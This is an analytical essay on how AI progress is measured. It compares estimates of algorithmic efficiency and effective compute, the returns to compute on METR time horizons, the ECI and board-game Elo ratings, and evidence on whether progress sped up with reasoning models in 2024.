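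Later estimates include both higher and lower figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how much capability rises with compute and attributes the rest of the rise at the frontier to efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a single equation to 809 models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trains small models with old and new methods and extrapolates the gains to larger models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) holds data and model size fixed.

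| Estimate | Coverage | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models on a composite index | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute per capability level, 2023–2025 | | 16–60× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average model, late 2022 to early 2025 | about 3.5× | |
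| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including after pretraining | 10× | 2–50× |

These figures don't all measure the same quantity. MIRI's is the rate at which the models using the least compute catch up with a level others have already reached, which is easier than raising the average. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the average model needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score at the end of the period than at the start, but the compute used by the smallest model from a major developer to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

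Sparse data can also produce absurd growth rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that training efficiency grows fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on falling prices rather than training runs. Ho says the best guess of 10× could change from one day to the next. The evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year".

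### One model, two efficiency gains

The definition of algorithmic progress requires equal performance but doesn't specify the test. In an invented example, a developer trains models of three sizes with an old method, then trains another model with a new method and one unit of compute.

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, 1 unit of compute | 50% | 20% |
| Old method, 3 units | 58% | 30% |
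| Old method, 10 units | 67% | 43% |
| **New method, 1 unit** | **58%** | **43%** |

On test A, a new-method model trained with 1 unit of compute matches an old-method model trained with 3 units, so the new method is 3 times as efficient. On test B, the same model matches an old-method model trained with 10 units, so the new method is 10 times as efficient. If the methods are a year apart and training compute grew 5× in that year, effective compute grew 15× by test A and 50× by test B, and both figures are correct.

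The calculation also works in log-odds. On test A, the new method adds 0.33 logits and ten times more compute adds 0.7, so the new method is equivalent to 0.33/0.7 ≈ 0.47 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 3×. On test B, the new method and ten times more compute each add 1.1 logits, so the new method is equivalent to 10× more compute. The efficiency gain therefore depends on how much the new method improves scores and on how much extra compute would have improved them.

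Mertens and colleagues found different growth rates on two benchmarks. Between late 2022 and early 2025, shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11 times more on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The midpoints of their first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly rates are roughly 3.5× and 4.4×.

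Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a sharper contrast between tests when they looked at the best models at each level of pretraining compute. They used earlier models to estimate the highest attainable score at each level on six tests, then checked those limits against later models. The limits still held on four tests but kept rising in mathematics. By that measure, efficiency rose in mathematics and barely changed on most of the other tests.

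A composite index doesn't remove the problem, because it depends on the benchmarks it includes. It also needs a reliable estimate of how much extra compute raises capability. The Rosetta paper estimated this from three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two families implied efficiency gains of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 implied 20×. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, which left more of the frontier's rise to be attributed to algorithms. The paper offers no explanation and describes the Llama 3.1 figure as more suspect.

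### Gains that grow with scale

The standard accounting gives each method a single efficiency number. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs, a common design for language models before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

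Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scale. These totals are uncertain because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the extension covers several orders of magnitude.

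The standard accounting credits these gains to algorithms, even though developers could get them only by buying more compute. If spending stalled, part of the algorithm factor would stall too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left out gains that vary with scale because its fits suggested they were negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the simple product misspecified and describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them.

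The growth rate also depends on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network at a time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that as developers scale these models up, their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

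### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earns rewards. This improves test scores, but the compute it uses often goes uncounted because few developers publish the figure. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, using a formula for pretraining. Their method therefore counts the gain from reinforcement learning as part of the algorithm factor.

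Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, and a year later spends 100 on each. Suppose also that the new model performs as well as the old recipe would have with ten times the compute. Counting only pretraining gives no growth in compute and a 10× gain in efficiency. Counting both gives about 2× more compute and a 5× gain in efficiency. Effective compute grows 10× either way, but the two counts support different forecasts, because part of the growth came from a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning that the developer can't easily repeat. Another such increase would take 10,000 units.

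The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that something like this happened, with developers improving models through reinforcement learning that used only a fraction of total training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using 10 times more pretraining compute. Anthropic's safety policy informally assumes, without giving reasons, that training after pretraining becomes 3× more efficient each year. Multiplying that by 3× a year for pretraining gives 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess.

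Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Training compute excludes this, but the resulting higher scores still raise estimates of effective compute. Giving the same model more time to think would therefore raise its effective compute without further training. A fair comparison would hold compute per answer fixed or report it separately.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, leads to a similar error. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. It looks more than 30 times as efficient only if the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The Rosetta paper excludes distilled models for this reason.

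### Secret methods

Many estimates assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Ho made this assumption in an earlier paper but now calls it clearly false. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may be high partly because its Phi models were trained on synthetic text, and the estimate omits any compute used to produce that text.

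Estimates of effective compute include a secret method only after its developer releases a model that uses it, and only if outsiders can estimate that model's compute. If their estimate is half the true figure, they overestimate the model's efficiency by a factor of two. Overestimated compute may affect Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In their data, the top model's compute rises nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which by their formula is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would then have used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run.

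Even evaluators with inside access can't make the missing information public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping rival developers.

### Uses and limits

Training compute is an input, so unlike a benchmark score it has no ceiling, and the same unit applies to a small model from 2012 and a frontier model from 2026. Compute growth has also been steady enough to extrapolate, so some forecasts of AI progress start from it. The efficiency factor is harder to track over long periods, because estimating it requires a test that suits both old and new models.

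Regulators need both factors to monitor training runs above a compute threshold. As methods improve, a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute, so the threshold has to fall to catch the same capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if progress were 3× a year, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP if it were 60×.

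Effective compute alone is not enough to determine what a model can do. A tenfold increase means that the old methods would have needed ten times as much compute to match the model on the chosen test. Determining whether the model can fix a bug, run an experiment or work for a day without help requires a measured relation between effective compute and performance.

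## What ten times more effective compute adds in each unit

Economists describe a relation like this by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the time horizon has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to effective compute, it grows as the square root of effective compute, so ten times more compute makes it 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times longer. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the number of time horizon doublings gained from ten times more effective compute is 3.32 multiplied by the elasticity. The ECI, logits and Elo ratings are already logarithmic, so the equivalent figure for them is the number of points gained from ten times more effective compute.

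### One trend, two explanations

The yearly gain in any unit is the gain per order of magnitude of effective compute multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude developers add each year. METR's doubling times give the yearly gain in time horizon. The table divides that gain by each of three growth rates for effective compute from the previous section to get the gain per order of magnitude.

| Doubling time | Doublings per order of magnitude if effective compute grows 10× a year | If it grows 16× a year | If it grows 52× a year |
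|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4.3 months | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

At a 3.6-month doubling time and 10× growth, the horizon lengthens in proportion to effective compute, an elasticity of 1.

Suppose the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6. If effective compute grew 10× a year throughout, each tenfold increase now produces about twice as many doublings as before. If each tenfold increase instead still produces 1.7 doublings, effective compute must now be growing about 88× a year. With training compute growing about 5× a year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 18.

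The time horizon alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If researchers use the horizon itself to measure efficiency, any speed-up counts as better algorithms by definition. To separate the two explanations, they need an estimate of the return to compute that holds the algorithms fixed.

### Families of models

Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same methods, and comparing the sizes isolates the effect of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this comparison for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fits one shared slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope is about 0.454, so ten times more compute makes the horizon about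 2.8 times longer, which is about 1.5 doublings.

Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons in that fit, those of the Qwen models, from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than is standard for METR's results. The inference gives each Qwen model the horizon that other models with the same score have had. If those other models were better at long tasks than the Qwen models for reasons unrelated to size, such as more training as agents, the method exaggerates what compute alone achieves.

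The line also levels off for the largest models. Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss raised the R² of the shared slope from 0.906 to 0.949. A curve with a falling elasticity fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

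The theoretical reason to expect a constant elasticity is that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's later results weaken this argument because the horizon's doubling time has shortened while training compute has kept growing at the same rate. With an elasticity of 0.454, a 3.6-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 160× a year. If training compute grows 5× a year, algorithms must improve about 32× a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of 2–50× but three times its best guess.

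*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by an average of 0.168 of the paper's units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Across three Llama families, the gain ranges from 7 to 11 points. By the paper's formula for converting capability into hours, 9 points equal 2.1 doublings of the time horizon, with a range of 1.5 to 2.5.

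The bottom of that range comes from Llama 3.1, one of the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues used, and it matches their 1.5 doublings. Much of the gap between 1.5 and 2.1 may therefore come from the choice of models rather than the unit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure by a different method. Its calibration attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) to algorithms and the rest to compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, compute then adds 1.3 doublings per order of magnitude, or 0.7 to 1.7 across the range.

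All these estimates are below the 2.8 to 3.3 doublings that METR's recent trends imply if effective compute grows 10× a year. Similarly, the index has been rising 14 points a year, which at 9 points per tenfold increase would require effective compute to grow about 33× a year. Either developers' algorithms are improving faster than 3× a year, or estimates from families of open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 understate how much compute improves the newest models.

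The return is higher when measured in raw compute, because extra compute can also be used to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. With estimates for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues' equations give about 2.9 doublings when training compute, experimental compute and research staff all grow tenfold, and 2.0 if the staff stays the same size.

### Compute in board games

Board games allow a cleaner test because the rules never change, one person can train hundreds of models, and in small games those models can be measured against a perfect player. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models were trained with AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. Jones then calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million matches between 2,800 snapshots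 taken during training.

Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9, until play was perfect. That is 2.9 logits, so a player trained with ten times the compute of its opponent should win about 95% of games. The same results can be expressed as problem difficulty, as with time horizons. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so ten times more compute was enough for perfect play on a board about 1.2 sizes larger.

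Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also measured how playing strength rises with compute, using Connect Four and Pentago. They point out that Elo is a logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, so a steady rise in Elo with the logarithm of compute means that strength rises as a power of compute. The exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. It was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, compared with about 1.3 in Jones's Hex data.

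Two games gave nearly identical returns and a third gave more than twice as much, with the same training method and unit. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The gap may come from the games themselves, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the work to Oware and Checkers, where strength also follows a power law over at least part of the range.

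Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of games, as if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* applies the same toy model to task length. The model predicts that the odds of winning scale with compute to the power of 1, which is 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. If the quantity of numbers drawn for a task is proportional to its length, the model also predicts that the horizon rises in proportion to compute. Measured powers are both above and below 1, so the model is a useful reference point but not a law.

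The table collects the estimates. The two rows for benchmarks use the slopes that Epoch AI gives for them.

| Measure | Gain from ten times more effective compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1.5 doublings | Whitfill and colleagues |
| ECI | 9 points (7–11) | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| Time horizon, converted from the index | 2.1 doublings (1.5–2.5) | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
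| WeirdML | 0.7 logits (from 50% to 68%) | index points × slope |
| ARC-AGI | 1.9 logits (from 50% to 87%) | index points × slope |
| Hex | 500 Elo points (2.9 logits) | Jones |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 Elo points (1.3 logits) | Neumann and Gros |

### The independent-steps model

A simple model links compute to the time horizon from first principles. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step wrong with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the horizon as follows:

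1. The chance of getting every step right is (1 − ε)^n.
2. Setting this equal to a target success rate q gives n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε).
3. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly −ε, so n ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

An AI with an error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises that length to 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon at any chosen success rate.

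By this arithmetic, errors compound, and people often conclude that long tasks are hopeless. Sinha and colleagues point out that it also means smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step can keep doubling the horizon. For the 50% horizon to go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Progress therefore seems to be slowing on a test of single steps, even though the horizon doubles each time.

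Fogelson and colleagues supply the remaining link, from compute to error. A model's loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The part of the loss that training can remove is inversely proportional to a small power of compute. For a task of T tokens, the chance of error is about T times this part, so halving the error means halving this part of the loss. That takes about 90 times more compute under the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for how loss falls as models and their training data grow.

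A 90-fold increase in effective compute, or 1.95 orders of magnitude, would double the horizon, so a tenfold increase would add about half a doubling. That would make the horizon 43% longer and cut errors by 30%. If effective compute grows 10× a year, the horizon should double about every two years. The families of models gained three to four times as many doublings per order of magnitude as this, and METR's trends imply three to six times as many.

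### Why the observed gains are larger

The easiest assumption to reject is that any mistake makes the task fail. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again, so a task fails only if the agent makes a mistake and doesn't notice or repair it. If a better model halves its rate of mistakes and the share it fails to repair, unrepaired mistakes fall to a quarter and the horizon doubles twice. Unrepaired mistakes would have to fall as the cube of the loss to turn half a doubling into the 1.5 doublings that Whitfill and colleagues found. That is possible, but nobody has measured it.

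The assumption of a constant error rate fails too. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of those that answered without thinking first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because of earlier mistakes. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the chat history, the more new ones the models made.

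An error rate that rises during a task makes extra accuracy less valuable, so it can't by itself explain why gains are larger than predicted. If the error rate grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, halving it throughout would make the horizon only 1.4 times as long. But a developer who stops the error rate from rising gets a large one-off gain. Models that think before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps in a single turn, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

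The jump of at least four and a half doublings between V3 and R1 came from training after pretraining. The yearly trend in time horizons includes such gains, but a growth rate for effective compute based on pretraining leaves them out. This helps explain why METR's recent trends exceed the 1.5 to 2.1 doublings seen within families of models. It doesn't explain why the gains within families exceed the independent-steps prediction, because models in a family were all trained with the same recipe.

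Loss may also be a poor guide to whether a model succeeds at a long task, because most tokens are routine and success depends on a few decisions. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on positions labelled by a perfect player poorly predicted how their playing strength grew. If errors on those few decisions fall faster than the average loss, the estimate of half a doubling is too low from the start.

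The independent-steps model also gets the shape of the success curve wrong. It predicts a 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon for every AI system, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) is 3.1. METR's ratio was about 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.6. Pooling easy and hard tasks of the same length probably accounts for part of the difference. The independent-steps model is more useful for showing how the horizon can grow without limit as the error rate falls toward zero than for predicting specific horizons.

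### Compute spent at run time

Developers can also improve performance by letting a finished model work for longer, but the gains from this extra compute shrink quickly. When METR tested GPT-5, it published curves showing how each model's horizon grew with its budget per task. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) compares these curves with lines of constant hourly cost, which is the cost of a task divided by the hours it takes a person. Each curve reaches a point where the hourly cost is lowest and then flattens.

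At the sweet spot, the horizon grows in proportion to spending, so ten times more spending adds 3.3 doublings. For GPT-5, Ord reads off an hourly cost of about $13 for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, so the spending limit per task rises from about $10 to $240. That is 25 times more money for tasks 2.7 times as long, or about one doubling for each tenfold increase in spending. Ord puts the saturation point where the slope is a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, and ten times more spending there adds only a third of a doubling.

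METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the prices of an older model, o1, so the dollar figures may be several times too high. But an error that multiplies every cost for a model by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The dollar figures are also spending limits, and a typical task costs less.

In Hex, run-time compute was a much better substitute for training compute. Jones found that a player trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with one-fifteenth of the run-time compute. For language models, Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises the possibility that the returns to reinforcement learning are higher than Ord estimated, noting that his main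 estimate compares the slopes of two panels in one OpenAI chart. Both panels show scores on a single mathematics competition.

The gain from ten times more compute therefore varies even for one model, depending on whether the compute goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning or run time, and on how much the developer already uses for each.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether a developer with little money appears to be catching up also depends on the unit. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer that triples its training spending every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper computing (1.36× a year) and better shared algorithms (2.8× a year), so effective compute grows 11.4× a year at the frontier and 3.8× on the fixed budget. On a logarithmic scale, the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 55% as fast as the frontier developer's.

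A measure is "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided more compute never lowers the score, because both developers approach the same limit. Success on tasks of a fixed length is meek because it can't pass 100%, while the time horizon is mighty.

Both of these measures can come from the same data. Fogelson and colleagues start the two developers level at GPT-4 in March 2023, use METR's original seven-month doubling time and set the 50% horizon at five times the 80% horizon. Their constants give these results:

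| Years since GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap in success rates rises to 33 percentage points after four years, then falls to 7 and then to 1. The gap in horizons grows from 10 hours to more than 150,000 hours. Fogelson and colleagues call such curves stylised, and the later horizons shouldn't be taken literally.

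A bounded measure can also hide a difference that matters. After eight years, success rates of 99.8% and 92% look close, but the fixed-budget model fails about 37 times as often. Counting the "nines" of reliability (one for 90%, two for 99%, three for 99.9%) gives an unbounded measure on which the gap keeps widening.

Not every unbounded measure is mighty. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, log log C, for a reason that takes only a few steps:

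1. If one developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor b, then after t years the logarithms of their compute are roughly t × log a and t × log b.
2. These logarithms grow further apart, but their ratio settles at log b / log a.
3. Taking logarithms again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, so on the log log C scale the gap never closes and never widens.

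A measure with reasonably regular growth is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C and mighty otherwise. For the two developers above, the gap in log log C stays at about 0.6. The ECI grows much faster, with log C, so at 9 points per order of magnitude the frontier would pull away by about 4.4 points a year. The time horizon grows faster still, as a power of C.

This result concerns the distant future, and real data cover only a limited range of compute. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP raises log log C by less than 0.04, so over any range that developers could test, a measure growing that slowly would be hard to tell from one that had stopped growing. The same unit can also be of different types in different settings. Elo is unbounded in principle, but in Hex and Connect Four it stops rising at perfect play. The time horizon grows as a power of training compute in Whitfill and colleagues'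 data, but flattens as run-time compute rises.

The comparison also assumes that the fixed-budget developer gets all the shared algorithmic progress. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, that developer falls further behind on every measure, though a bounded gap still closes eventually if some progress spreads.

The delay between the frontier and the fixed-budget developer reaching the same level is 3.3 years in every unit. The frontier reaches a horizon of 11 hours, or equivalently an 89% success rate on one-hour tasks, after four years, and the fixed-budget developer reaches it after 7.3. The delay doesn't depend on the unit because measuring it requires only a scale that puts models in order.

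## Whether the units agree that progress sped up

A sudden change in the pace of AI progress should appear on the same date in every unit. If progress sped up in 2024, the trends in both the index and the time horizon should steepen in 2024.

An early analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on both ECI and METR's time horizon. The best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before, a 90% increase. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. That means 40% more doublings a year, enough to shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

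The agreement is loose. The two dates are six months apart, and the first reasoning models came out between them, in September 2024. The speed-ups also differ in size, so a doubling of the horizon does not always correspond to the same number of index points.

The index's early scores probably cause part of the mismatch. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis and advises caution with any score from before 2023. In its table, the record rises from 104 for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, to 127 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or 10 points a year. Measured from GPT-3.5, a March 2022 model that scores 119, the rise is only 4 points a year. If the later pace was 15 points a year, progress sped up 1.5-fold when Gopher is the starting point and 3.6-fold when GPT-3.5 is.

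### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a stricter study that judged each candidate trend by how well it predicted the performance of later models. The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML programming tests. On the horizon measure, progress is accelerating if the doubling time is shrinking.

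Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | How the pace changes over time |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | It stays constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have one constant pace and other models another, with a possible jump between the lines |
| Line with at most one bend | It changes once, on the date that fits best, or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but ever more slowly |
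| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

The test, called expanding-window cross-validation, works like this:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest results, using at least four or five data points.
2. Use the fitted curve to predict the results that came later, and record the typical size of the errors.
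3. Add the next result to the fitting data, and repeat until the data run out.

Epoch AI measured prediction errors over several periods, from the next model alone to everything in the following 12 months, and used six months ahead as its main measure. The first predictions start from January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single result, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

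The choice of models could also affect the answer, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third used the best score available on each day. The fourth filled the gaps between records with straight lines, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

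On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI later gave the ECI's two slopes as 14 and 6 points a year, a ratio of 2.3. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

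The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more compute for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out intermediate steps. The curves can't separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. First, WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits. Second, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real acceleration.

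Epoch AI's main caveat is that the three measures that sped up all lean towards programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures also aren't independent, since they cover the same models and the ECI is partly calculated from the mathematics benchmarks.

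### A distortion both measures could share

Critics have a rival explanation, in which models improved steadily and the tests changed. Their argument has five steps:

1. An index like the ECI spaces models correctly only if every benchmark's success curve has the same S shape, apart from its position and steepness, and if all the benchmarks measure the same ability.
2. Designers released a flood of new benchmarks from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which tilted the index's single scale towards the strengths of reasoning models.
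3. A tilt of this kind should make the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, and they do. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without the mild penalty that pulls the slopes together.
4. METR's suite has a similar seam. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of very short software tasks, and most of the rest comes from HCAST, whose tasks are longer. Frontier models' raw scores began to rise faster at around 25%, just where the short tasks run out, and they reached that point in about 2024.
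5. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because an agent has to get a whole chain of steps right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. A gain of 5 percentage points on single steps becomes a gain of 25 on the whole task.

If all this is correct, a steady rise in ability would look like a speedup on both charts in the same year, and their agreement would show only that both sets of tests changed then.

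Critics also point to METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by about 25% when METR counted the short tasks it had failed as successes. They argue that the single logistic curve was a compromise between a shallow slope on short tasks and a steep slope on long ones, and that the change removed the shallow part. But a few careless failures on easy tasks would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't prove that the suite's short and long tasks differ in this way.

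### How much of the bend the tests could explain

The fit estimates each benchmark's discrimination, so higher discrimination distorts the ECI only to the extent that the fit underestimates it. Suppose the new benchmarks really discriminate twice as sharply as the old ones, as the fit without the penalty suggests, but the index treats them as 1.5 times as sharp. The index would then overstate recent gains by a third relative to earlier ones. Correcting this would cut the early analysis's speed-up from 1.9-fold to about 1.4-fold, which means the penalty would account for only about half the speed-up. This estimate is rough because discrimination estimates made without the penalty are noisy.

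METR's chart has less room for distortion. In log-odds, the success curve for the chain of ten steps is only about 1.4 times as steep as the curve for a single step. Steeper curves also don't bend the trend on their own, because steepness hardly affects the gain in score when tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty. The trend bends only if the longer tasks are closer together in difficulty or the fitting error grows along the scale.

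The edit to Opus 4.6's results, which cut its horizon from 12 hours to 9, or by 0.4 of a doubling, gives some idea of the fitting error. At METR's pace for models since 2024, the horizon doubled about five times between October 2024 and Opus 4.6's release in February 2026. Even if the error inflated Opus 4.6's horizon and didn't affect the October 2024 models, it would account for less than a tenth of that progress. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, which dropped METR's assumption about task length, also reproduced METR's spacing of the models almost exactly, though it used the same tasks and so would share any discontinuity in them.

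Some evidence favours the critics. WeirdML, a single test with low discrimination and no joins, shows no bend. The mathematics index seems to bend less than the ECI, and its only benchmark from before 2024 has a discrimination 30–40% lower than the others. That difference is too small for a broken scale to produce a large bend. METR found a steeper trend in its original paper when it fitted the HCAST tasks alone. But each of these results has another explanation, and Epoch AI's account of WeirdML is at least as plausible as the critics'.

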